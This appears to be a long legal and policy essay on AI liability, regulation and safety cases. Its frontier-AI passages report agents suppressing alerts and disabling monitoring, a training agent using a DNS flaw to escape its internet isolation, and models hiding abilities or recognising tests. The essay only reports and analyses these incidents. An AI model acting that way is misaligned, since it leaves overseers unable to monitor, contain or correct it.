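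The AI Act comes closest to requiring particular tests. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make the models misbehave. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a company to withdraw the model. To impose a fine, it must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, but it does not have to show that the model hurt anyone.

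None of these laws clearly covers the skipped self-harm evaluation. One user's injury is far below the American threshold for catastrophic risk, and Colorado's law exempts most general chatbots. The Commission could act only if it treated encouragement of self-harm as a systemic risk.

Another California law, SB 243, fits the example better. Since January 2026, it has required companies that run "companion" chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, but it does not specify an evaluation. It also lets people sue, but only if the violation injured them, so a user would again have to prove causation.

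### The Midas Project complaint

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's allegation that the framework required extra safeguards for such a model and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without them. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

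OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the framework required the safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal experts agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the best results in the world on tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

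A regulator could settle this dispute without asking whether the model had harmed anyone. It would have to decide what the framework meant when OpenAI released the model, and whether the substitute tests were a reasonable way to apply it. OpenAI explained its interpretation in a safety report it published with the model. An internal document from before the release would be better evidence if it showed that staff already understood the framework this way.

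OpenAI's sincerity might not be a complete defense. SB 53's ban on misleading statements has an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but a company can also be fined simply for failing to comply with its framework. The size of the fine depends on how serious the violation was.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No finding or penalty over the release is publicly known. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires only that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

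This also means a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. If OpenAI's framework had never mentioned these safeguards, the Midas Project would have had no basis for its complaint, even though the model would have been no safer.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, after an incident with an actual victim, the July break-in at Hugging Face. He had served an investigative subpoena at the end of September, while also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

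California's suit accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Attorney General Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance because it endangers critical infrastructure and the public, and that the company's safety promises were deceptive (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them.

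Public nuisance and deception are both much older legal theories than SB 53, and neither has its cap of $1 million per violation. But to prove public nuisance, California will have to show that OpenAI's conduct seriously threatened the public, not just that it broke a promise. The Hugging Face intrusion is much better evidence of this than a missing safeguard on a model that had done no damage. The intrusion also helps with the deception claim, because the state can compare a concrete event with what OpenAI had said about its safety.

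OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It also cited its published technical reports and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Similar problems at other companies would not excuse a false statement by OpenAI, but they may affect whether its precautions were unreasonable.

OpenAI had also published some of the evidence now in the complaint. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This is another example of the penalty for knowledge that Wagner described.

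### The federal proposals

Congress has not passed an equivalent of SB 53. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws and let organisations evaluate models without a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

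A demanding standard is reasonable for blocking a model, which could cost a company billions of dollars and deprive many people of a useful product. But a skipped evaluation would do little to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. It could even make this harder to prove, because a developer that had never tested its model for a danger would have no alarming results to hand over. The government would need to be able to test the model itself quickly enough to act before any harm occurred.

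The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme before release. A company that released a model without doing so would owe at least $1 million a day. The government would have to prove only that the company had not taken part, even if the model was harmless.

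Federal regulators may rely on companies' promises. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that AI companies had begun working to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework laid out by President Trump, and that the FTC was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. If a company falsely told its customers that it followed the framework, the FTC could treat this as deception. Deception, unlike unfairness, does not require proof that substantial injury is likely, so the FTC could avoid one of the problems it had with LabMD.

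### Acting early against punishing harmless lapses

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that regulation in advance works better than lawsuits when a company could not pay for the harm it might do, or would probably not be sued for it. Both conditions apply to some AI risks. A developer with $500 million in revenue could not compensate the victims of an attack that did many billions of dollars of damage. For ordinary injuries, a careless company may never pay for most of the harm it does, because specific causation is hard to prove.

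Acting early also makes the facts easier to establish. A regulator that finds a skipped evaluation in the week after launch can still examine the model, interview the manager and order the company to run the test. By the time a claimant sues, much of this evidence may be gone.

But Shavell also thought that regulation works worse when companies know much more than the regulator about the risks and how to reduce them. AI companies do know much more, and this is the best argument for letting them write their own frameworks. A regulator that imposed its own list of tests might choose the wrong ones. Research on MISRA-C shows how easily this can happen, since violations of most of its rules did not predict faults. Punishing companies for breaking such rules would cost money and might not prevent any harm.

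Enforcement can itself hurt people. In late 2022 FDA inspectors visited a factory in India owned by Intas Pharmaceuticals and found serious quality control failures, including shredded records. Intas stopped production. The factory had supplied about half of the cisplatin, a common cancer drug, used in American hospitals, and in 2023 many hospitals ran short. The FDA had good reason to distrust the factory, since shredding records is much worse than keeping them untidily, and it did not need to show that the drug was unsafe. But enforcing the rules also harmed the patients who went without cisplatin.

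Strict rules may also protect established companies. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it had lobbied against the law a year earlier. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) thought the request might partly be an attempt to prevent a catastrophe but could also create an obstacle for competitors. The revenue threshold limits this risk because most of the obligations do not apply to small companies, but it also means a small company with a dangerous model may have few duties.

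The size of the penalty matters to both arguments. In the earlier invented example, running the self-harm evaluation would have delayed the launch and cost the company $3 million. If the maximum fine were $1 million, skipping the evaluation would still save the company money, even if it were certain that a regulator would catch it. A fine based on worldwide turnover could be large enough to change that, but would be hard to justify for a lapse that turned out to be harmless and that the company quickly corrected.

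Regulators can avoid some of this difficulty by ordering the missing work before deciding on a punishment. If a law had required the self-harm evaluation, a regulator that found it missing could give the chatbot company a month to run it. A company whose chatbot passed would pay for the test and perhaps a small fine. If the chatbot failed, the regulator would have evidence of actual danger to justify a larger fine or an order to withdraw the chatbot, and could act before the user's conversation took place.

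## Safety cases

A regulator can order a company to run a missing test only if it knows the test is missing. In some industries the law reduces this problem by requiring companies to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If a company has skipped an important test, part of the argument will lack evidence, and the regulator can refuse permission until the company supplies that evidence.

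### How a safety case works

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives, the argument, the evidence, and the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). They put the main claim at the top and divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test report or analysis to support.

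Suppose the company in the chatbot example had to make a safety case about self-harm. Its top claim might be that harmful replies will reach users in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations about self-harm. The company would argue that the model rarely writes such replies, and that a separate program, called a filter, checks each reply before the user sees it and blocks most of the harmful ones.

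| Smaller claim | Planned evidence | After the manager cuts the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows the main ways its chatbot could encourage self-harm | Advice from clinicians and reports about earlier chatbots | Evidence in place |
| The model writes a harmful reply in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations about self-harm | The self-harm evaluation, with 30,000 test conversations | No evidence |
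| The filter blocks at least 90% of harmful replies | Tests on a collection of harmful replies | Evidence in place |
| Staff will notice and correct problems soon after release | A rehearsal | Evidence in place |

The case holds only for adult users, for this version of the model with the filter switched on, and for conversations of up to 100 messages, the longest that the company planned to test.

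Without the evaluation, the company has no basis for the number in its top claim. If the model writes harmful replies in one conversation in 100, a filter that works as promised will still let them through in one conversation in 1,000, which is a hundred times the limit. The company could run the evaluation, find other evidence, or make a weaker claim and hope the regulator accepts it.

### What changes about proof

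The developer has to justify the system's safety before release, and a regulator that remains unconvinced can refuse permission without proving that the system is dangerous. A claimant in court still has to prove her own case, but she and any official investigators can start from the safety case's written list of claims and check which were false, which never had proper evidence, and which were true until something changed.

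This list would help the chatbot user. Calabresi's rule requires that her injury be the type of harm the precaution guarded against. The company could hardly deny that it was, because it would have written down that the evaluation was meant to limit encouragement of self-harm.

She could also more easily prove the weakest of the three steps in the earlier invented calculation, the 0.7 probability that the company would have fixed a problem the evaluation found. If the law required approval, a failed evaluation would have kept the chatbot off the market until the company fixed it, even if its managers were indifferent. That step would then be close to certain, and the probability that the evaluation would have prevented her injury would rise from 0.45 to about 0.64.

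One harmful conversation doesn't prove that the top claim was false. A service with a million conversations about self-harm a day could give harmful replies in several of them and still stay within its limit. Investigators would need to retest the model to find out whether the true rate was higher than the company claimed.

### Four ways a safety case can fail

A company that makes no safety case breaks any law that requires one, but the omission is poor evidence of causation. The omission relates to every danger the product might pose, so it resembles speeding, which in Abraham's account of negligence raises many risks at once. To prove causation, the claimant would have to reconstruct what a proper safety case would have contained and what the evidence for it would have revealed.

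A safety case can also contain a faulty argument. The chatbot company multiplied one in 10,000 by the 10% of harmful replies that its filter misses. The calculation works only if the filter does as well on the model's actual harmful replies as it did on the test collection. If those replies mostly come late in a conversation and are harmful only in light of earlier messages, a filter that reads one reply at a time might miss nearly all of them. This flaw supports an inference about causation if the user was harmed by the kind of reply that the argument overlooked, which her expert could check by running the filter on her transcript.

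False evidence supports the strongest inference. If staff recorded a pass when the chatbot had failed, the evaluation did find the problem, and an honest report would have stopped the release. Stale evidence was accurate for an earlier version of the model or an earlier group of users. Its value to the claimant depends on whether the change affected the behaviour that hurt her, so an expert would want to test both versions.

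Finally, someone may operate the system outside the stated conditions. If the user's conversation ran to 300 messages, the company had no evidence that its chatbot was safe for the last 200. If the encouraging replies came only after the hundredth message, and the company could have ended conversations there but chose not to, causation is fairly easy to argue. But if the user got round an age check that worked well, that is evidence against the company being at fault.

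### Offshore platforms after Piper Alpha

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The idea spread after a series of accidents led people to doubt that fixed rules made companies think hard enough about their own risks.

The worst offshore accident among these was on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, where explosions and fire killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) cites the disaster as an example of substandard safety documentation.

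Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every offshore operator prepare a safety case, and regulations made in 1992 required it. An operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its case. The operator must review the case thoroughly at least every five years and follow the safety procedures it describes. Departing from them is an offence even if nobody is hurt, unless the operator can prove a defence, for example that following them would have been less safe. As under California's SB 53, the company writes many of the rules it must follow, but offshore the regulator has to accept them first.

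No disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha has struck a British platform since, but this is limited evidence that safety cases work, because Piper Alpha was the only one in roughly 25 years of North Sea drilling before the regulations. If such disasters happened at random, on average once every 25 years, there would be about a 26% chance of none between 1993 and 2026 even if safety cases did nothing. A fall in smaller accidents would also be hard to credit to safety cases, because Britain made other changes at about the same time, including moving offshore safety to a new regulator and requiring emergency valves on pipelines.

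*Safety cases for frontier AI* finds little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and notes that such evidence is hard to produce. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but many write or review safety cases for a living. A court that treated the lack of a safety case as proof that a product was more dangerous would be relying mainly on expert judgement, as it would with the older software standards.

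### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire in mid-air and was lost over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The fleet already had a safety case. Haddon-Cave (2009) explains in *The Nimrod Review* that the aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

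Haddon-Cave, a barrister the government had asked to investigate, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It contained many errors and missed the key dangers. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and about another 30% unclassified. Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Cullen's earlier warning, from a railway inquiry, that safety cases were "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

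Haddon-Cave also concluded that if the authors had done the work properly, they would have identified the fire risks, the risks would have been dealt with, and the loss of XV230 "would have been avoided" (reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). The chatbot user has to prove the same three steps to establish causation after a skipped evaluation.

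Haddon-Cave could connect the poor safety case to the crash because investigators had a good account of the fire. Fuel had probably escaped around the time of air-to-air refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. A competent engineer could have found this design hazard on the ground, and there were known ways to remove it. The poor safety case explained why nobody had done so. Without the account of the fire, Haddon-Cave could have condemned the safety case just as strongly, but not as a contributor to the crash.

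A finished safety case is therefore weak evidence of care by itself. In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the faults of this one, including its bureaucratic length, obscure language, prior assumptions of safety and audits that looked only at process. A court can look for the same faults in an AI developer's documents. If every claim is ticked off and the authors never recorded a doubt or changed the product, they may have decided it was safe before they started.

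Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that authors would set out what could go wrong instead of collecting reasons for confidence. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

### Self-driving vehicles

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, applies safety cases to products that rely on machine learning. Koopman, the plaintiffs' expert in *Bookout*, led the drafting. The standard lists the subjects a safety case must cover and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate.

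It also requires developers to attach measurements to their claims and keep checking them on the road. For example, a company might claim that its car detects pedestrians at least 50 metres away. If the car's records show that it often detects them only at 30 metres, the claim is false, and the company should find this out before the car hits anyone. After a collision, the same records could show whether late detection contributed.

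California's new autonomous vehicle rules made safety cases part of its permit system. The state adopted them on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that applicants must submit a structured safety case covering hardware, software and readiness to operate. Light vehicles also need at least 100,000 test miles before commercial driverless service, and heavy ones need a million.

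The mileage California requires for a light vehicle is too low to support a claim about deaths. Road crashes in the United States kill roughly 1.2 people for every 100 million miles driven. By the formula used earlier for software, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars had a lower death rate. That is 2,500 times the California requirement, so the company has to rely on other evidence and on an argument that connects that evidence to the claim.

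The rules also cover outdated evidence and changed conditions. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must get its permit modified before making any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation and the days the vehicles run. A modification brings new safety-case duties. A similar rule would be a much heavier burden for a chatbot company that changes its model every few weeks, although the rule could limit the new work to claims the change might affect.

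Britain is still writing its rules. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must publish safety principles that officials will use to decide which vehicles may drive themselves. The UK government published a draft in *Automated vehicles* (2026) on 17 June. Its ten principles are meant to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government plans to finish the detailed regulations by the second half of 2027.

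The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies whose 2022 report led to the Act, had recommended that applicants submit a safety case. They also proposed a heavier penalty when a company hid an increased risk of one type of accident and an accident of that type then killed or seriously injured someone. Like Calabresi's rule, this proposal requires the accident to match the risk the company created or concealed. Neither country's rules have been in force long enough to show whether they reduce crashes.

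### Frontier AI

Proposals to use safety cases for the most advanced AI models date from 2024. Clymer and colleagues set out four arguments a developer might make: that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* followed in October. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

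The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models, began researching safety cases in 2024. One of its examples is a template for arguing that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks. Another, from 2025, concerns a hypothetical AI agent that a developer uses internally and that might try to smuggle out data. A red team designs a version of the agent that deliberately tries to steal the data. The developer then argues that safeguards strong enough to stop this version would also stop the real agent, without claiming that the real agent is trustworthy.

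That argument depends on the red team getting the model to perform as well as it can and on the safeguards working as well in real use as in the test. If the agent later stole data, investigators could check both assumptions.

Feakins and colleagues object that the template on cyberattacks attaches test results directly to a claim without explaining why those results support it. Their broader complaint is that most of this work treats a model as safe because the developer found nothing wrong at the end. An aircraft, they argue, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". On this view, a proper safety case has to include evidence about the development process, such as what the developer removed from the training data and why.

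OpenAI began working towards safety cases after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training process rewards the results.) It wrote that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, and that it was still working on a framework for the practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Each review assesses the model and its safeguards.

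*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes a September incident that illustrates how investigators might use a safety case for training. An agent in training was supposed to have no internet access. It found a flaw in the settings of the domain name system, which matches internet names to addresses, and used the flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours.

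A safety case for that training run would probably have claimed that the agent could not reach the internet, that staff would notice if it did, and that they could stop it quickly. The first claim was false, the second held up well, and the third looks doubtful. OpenAI has since added two independent barriers, and a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Investigators could also see how the incident happened, because the monitoring had recorded what the agent did.

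### Who reviews the cases and who sees them

OpenAI mostly reviews itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The November document keeps the advisory group and the committee. An offshore operator, by contrast, needs the regulator to accept its safety case.

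Some outsiders do get access to a company's systems. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced on 16 November that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring on site. They can find errors that OpenAI missed, but this access does not give them the power to refuse a release.

The company publishes test results in system cards and has promised to disclose safeguard failures, where possible and appropriate, even if they did no harm. A system card may give a test score without the argument that connects it to a claim about safety. The full safety case, the reviewers' objections and the versions they sent back would be more useful to a court.

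California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act do not require a safety case by name. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes close, because developers that sign it must explain to the European Commission why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable and what would make that explanation invalid. In California, a developer that promised a safety case in its published framework could be fined for releasing a model without one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and EU law, dates from May 2026, before the company announced that it was working towards safety cases.

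In September, OpenAI called on Congress to require testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reports and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Such a law could turn a voluntary safety case into a process duty.

### Whether anyone can support the top claim

Critics doubt that current science can support a claim that a very capable model will not cause a catastrophe. The developer has to show either that the model can't cause one or that it won't. Showing that it can't gets harder as models improve, and by August 2026 OpenAI was warning that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber ability in its framework. Showing that it won't requires evidence about how the model will behave when it isn't being tested, but recent models often recognise tests. OpenAI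 calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

One reply is that a developer that cannot show that its model is trustworthy may still be able to show that the model cannot escape containment. OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring during research because it believes alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) cannot yet prevent harm by itself. But containment failed in July and September. It also ends when employees start using the model for real work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code. This argument is therefore much stronger for training than for release.

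Another reply is that an incomplete case is useful if it stops a launch. OpenAI says it may halt training or hold back a model when the evidence falls short. Whether a launch is stopped depends on who judges the evidence, because a developer under pressure to release may accept a weak argument that an independent regulator would send back.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, and worries that writing safety cases would harm their thinking. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk from the start of development. The team that wrote the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft had almost four years to do that and mostly produced paperwork, so Feakins and colleagues' argument is convincing only where somebody has the knowledge and authority to reject a bad case.

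The scientific objection is much weaker for harms that are common enough to measure, such as a chatbot's encouragement of self-harm.

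## How the rule changes what developers do

When courts infer fault from poor development records, a developer can protect itself by improving its practice, by producing better paperwork without changing anything else, or by not looking for risks or recording them. For example, a company that can measure how often its chatbot encourages self-harm may decide not to if claimants could use the result against it. The details of the rule determine which option costs the developer least.

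### Deciding whether to run a test

In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) compared several versions of negligence. Companies do the right amount of research if courts hold them to the care that a properly informed company would have taken. Under other versions, they may do too much or too little.

In the earlier invented example, the self-harm evaluation was worth running because it would cost the company $3 million and prevent an average of five injuries costing $1 million each. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the chatbot has a flaw that would injure 12 users. If there is a flaw, the evaluation would certainly find it, and a repair that costs almost nothing would then prevent ten of the 12 injuries, which gives the average of five.

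Under one possible legal rule, claimants can rarely prove their case without the company's own test results. They win 10% of the time if there is no record of a test, and 90% of the time if a record proves that the company knew about the flaw. Under a second rule, the company must test and keep the results. Claimants then win 80% of the time if the record is missing, because that counts against the company, and 50% of the time if a record shows a prompt test and repair, which counts partly in the company's favour.

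| What the company does | Average cost if claimants need its test results | Average cost if it has a duty to test and record |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the evaluation | $0.6 million | $4.8 million |
| Runs it, repairs any flaw, keeps no record | $3.1 million | $3.8 million |
| Runs it, repairs any flaw, keeps the record | $3.9 million | $3.5 million |

Under the first rule, the company skips the evaluation, partly because of the delay. But even if the evaluation were free, running it and keeping the results would raise the company's average damages from $0.6 million to $0.9 million, although the company would have prevented most of the injuries. Wagner described this penalty for knowledge.

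Under the second rule, the company runs the evaluation and keeps the record. Both halves of the rule are necessary. If a record still gave claimants a 90% chance of winning, the company would run the evaluation but save $100,000 by keeping no record of it.

The duty may also fail if causation is too hard to prove. Many claimants, like the chatbot user, will have a history of depression that the company can blame. Skipping the evaluation is the cheapest choice unless claimants would then win more than about 58% of the time. If they won only 40% of the time, a regulator's fine would have to add at least $1.1 million to the average cost of skipping to stop it from being the cheapest choice.

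Lawmakers could instead keep test results out of court. American courts already do something similar with repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot prove negligence or a defect by pointing to a repair that a company made after an accident, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make such repairs. Excluding test results would keep the company in the example from being penalized for what its tests found, but it would still save money by skipping them. If claimants won 10% of the time whatever the company did, testing would cost it $3.1 million and skipping the test $0.6 million.

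Insurance can add to that reward. A company that learns its product is unusually dangerous may have to pay a higher premium, a possibility known as classification risk. In *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2015) find that classification risk may even give information about risk a negative value for society.

### Duties to publish what a company finds

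A duty to disclose test results can discourage testing in the same way. In a model by Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, each firm can pay to learn *h*, the harm its product will cause on average. Customers buy less of a product they think is dangerous, so the firm's profit, π(*h*), falls as *h* rises. If the firm must disclose what it learns, it will do the research only if the cost is no more than

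E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*])

If a firm must disclose what it learns about its product's risk, the research is worth the firm's average profit when customers know the true risk, minus its profit when they assume an average risk. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can publish good results and withhold bad ones, which makes the research more valuable, so more firms do it. Customers become suspicious when a firm publishes nothing, but they cannot tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never did the research.

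Mandatory disclosure gives customers more of the information firms have, but it also leads firms to learn less about their products. Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall. The government could avoid the problem by also requiring firms to research their products, but in practice it requires only narrow research. For example, American bicycle makers have to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and they do not have to test how long the cables last.

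Firms in the model cannot use what they learn from testing to make their products safer, so the model leaves out an important benefit of testing. But its main lesson applies to AI laws such as California's SB 53, which let developers choose their own tests. A company that must publish its results has a reason to choose tests it expects to pass.

### What employees learn not to write

Companies respond to the risk of litigation by controlling what their employees write. In 2008 General Motors gave staff a presentation with a list of 69 words and phrases to avoid, including "defect", for which it suggested "does not perform to design". The list became public in 2014, during a scandal over ignition switches that could turn off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags. Anton Valukas, a lawyer the company hired to investigate, reported that some employees took no notes at safety meetings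 because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any.

In August 2024, in the American government's case over Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta found that the company had successfully trained its employees not to create damaging evidence. Google had also automatically deleted internal chats after 24 hours unless someone chose to save them. Mehta criticised the company but did not sanction it, because doing so would not have changed the outcome.

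These cases are good evidence that companies choose their words with courts in mind, but weaker evidence that they run fewer tests. Running fewer tests would be more dangerous and is much harder to observe. Still, an engineer who is not allowed to write "defect" may find it harder to convince a manager that one exists.

Developers have some reason to fear jurors. In a study published in 2000, the economist W. Kip Viscusi asked several hundred mock jurors to judge a carmaker that had not made a safety improvement. They tended to punish it more severely if it had first compared the cost of the improvement with the value of the lives it would save. A company can therefore be punished more for carefully considering a risk and accepting it than for never considering it.

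Other companies may respond with too much paperwork, like the team that wrote the Nimrod's safety case. An evaluation report that led a company to delay a launch is much better evidence of care than a hundred-page document that every manager signed on the same afternoon.

### Judging with hindsight

Jurors know that the harm happened, and hindsight bias makes it seem more predictable than it was. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, some participants had to decide whether a city should pay someone to watch a bridge for signs of flooding. Others were told that the city had not done so and that a flood had followed, and had to decide whether the city had been negligent. Only 24% of the first group thought the precaution was necessary, but 57% of the second group thought the city was negligent for not taking it. Warning participants about hindsight bias made no significant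 difference.

Development records can reduce hindsight bias or make it worse. They preserve what employees thought before anyone was hurt, so a jury does not have to guess. But a careful company might list 200 possible dangers before a release and decide that 150 are too unlikely to test for. If one of those 150 happens, its entry on the list will look like a warning the company ignored. A judge could reduce the unfairness by letting the jury see the whole list and the reasons for each decision. A duty to run a specific test helps more, because lawmakers decide the test is necessary before they know which product will hurt someone.

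Predictability is also one of the better arguments for letting a company use its development practice as a defence. If the company and the court both know in advance which practices are good enough, a jury cannot raise the standard after an accident. Musser (2025) describes a common worry that liability will become unpredictable if judges and juries define software quality for themselves.

### Good practice as a defence

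A compliance defence lets a company answer a claim by proving that it followed a law or standard. Courts usually treat compliance, like industry custom, as evidence of care, which a jury may reject. A safe harbour is stronger, because a company that followed the specified practices cannot be held liable even if a jury thinks it should have done more.

Safe harbours can change behaviour. Under American copyright law, websites are not liable for their users' uploads if they remove pirated material when its owner complains, and nearly all of them comply, according to Lawfare. But removing a film from a website stops the infringement directly, and anyone can check that it has gone. Nobody can be as sure that a particular development practice makes a chatbot safer.

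In 2018, Ohio passed a safe harbour for data breach lawsuits that relied mainly on NIST standards. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi doubts that such standards offer a quick fix for software liability. NIST's AI framework would be hard to use as a safe harbour because it sets no limit on risk.

In *Standards for Software Liability*, Dempsey proposes basing liability on the product and considering the developer's process only for the safe harbour. Existing frameworks for secure software mostly cover process and are not specific enough to determine who is liable. Dempsey would start with a floor, a list of specific flaws that no product should have, based partly on a catalogue of common software weaknesses that the MITRE Corporation maintains for the government. A company whose product has one of these flaws would be liable however carefully it had worked. For harder-to-detect flaws,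 the safe harbour would let a company escape liability by proving that it followed good practice.

Under this scheme, the chatbot user would not need the release plan if her chatbot's flaw was on the list. The list might include giving practical instructions for suicide to someone who has said they want to die. A subtler flaw, such as replies that become more encouraging over a long night, would not be on it. The company would then need to prove good practice, and it would probably lose the safe harbour because it skipped the evaluation.

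The proposal uses evidence about the development process to judge the company's conduct, for which it is relatively reliable, rather than to guess what is wrong with the product. But AI has no catalogue of flaws as well established as MITRE's, and many harmful replies depend on the conversation around them. The safe harbour also needs evidence that the specified practices work, and Just Security points out that there is little scientific evidence on which software security measures are effective. If we don't know whether leaving out a practice makes software more dangerous, we can't be confident that following it makes software safe enough to excuse the company.

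### California's SB 813

California considered a strong safe harbour for AI in 2025 but ended up with almost none. The original SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a complete defence except against claims of intentional misconduct, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

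Supporters, including a group of academics, argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary government agencies to keep up with, and that independent experts could keep the standards up to date. The defence also gave companies a reason to accept outside scrutiny that no law required. Without the defence, a company that expected to win most lawsuits might see little point in letting inspectors in.

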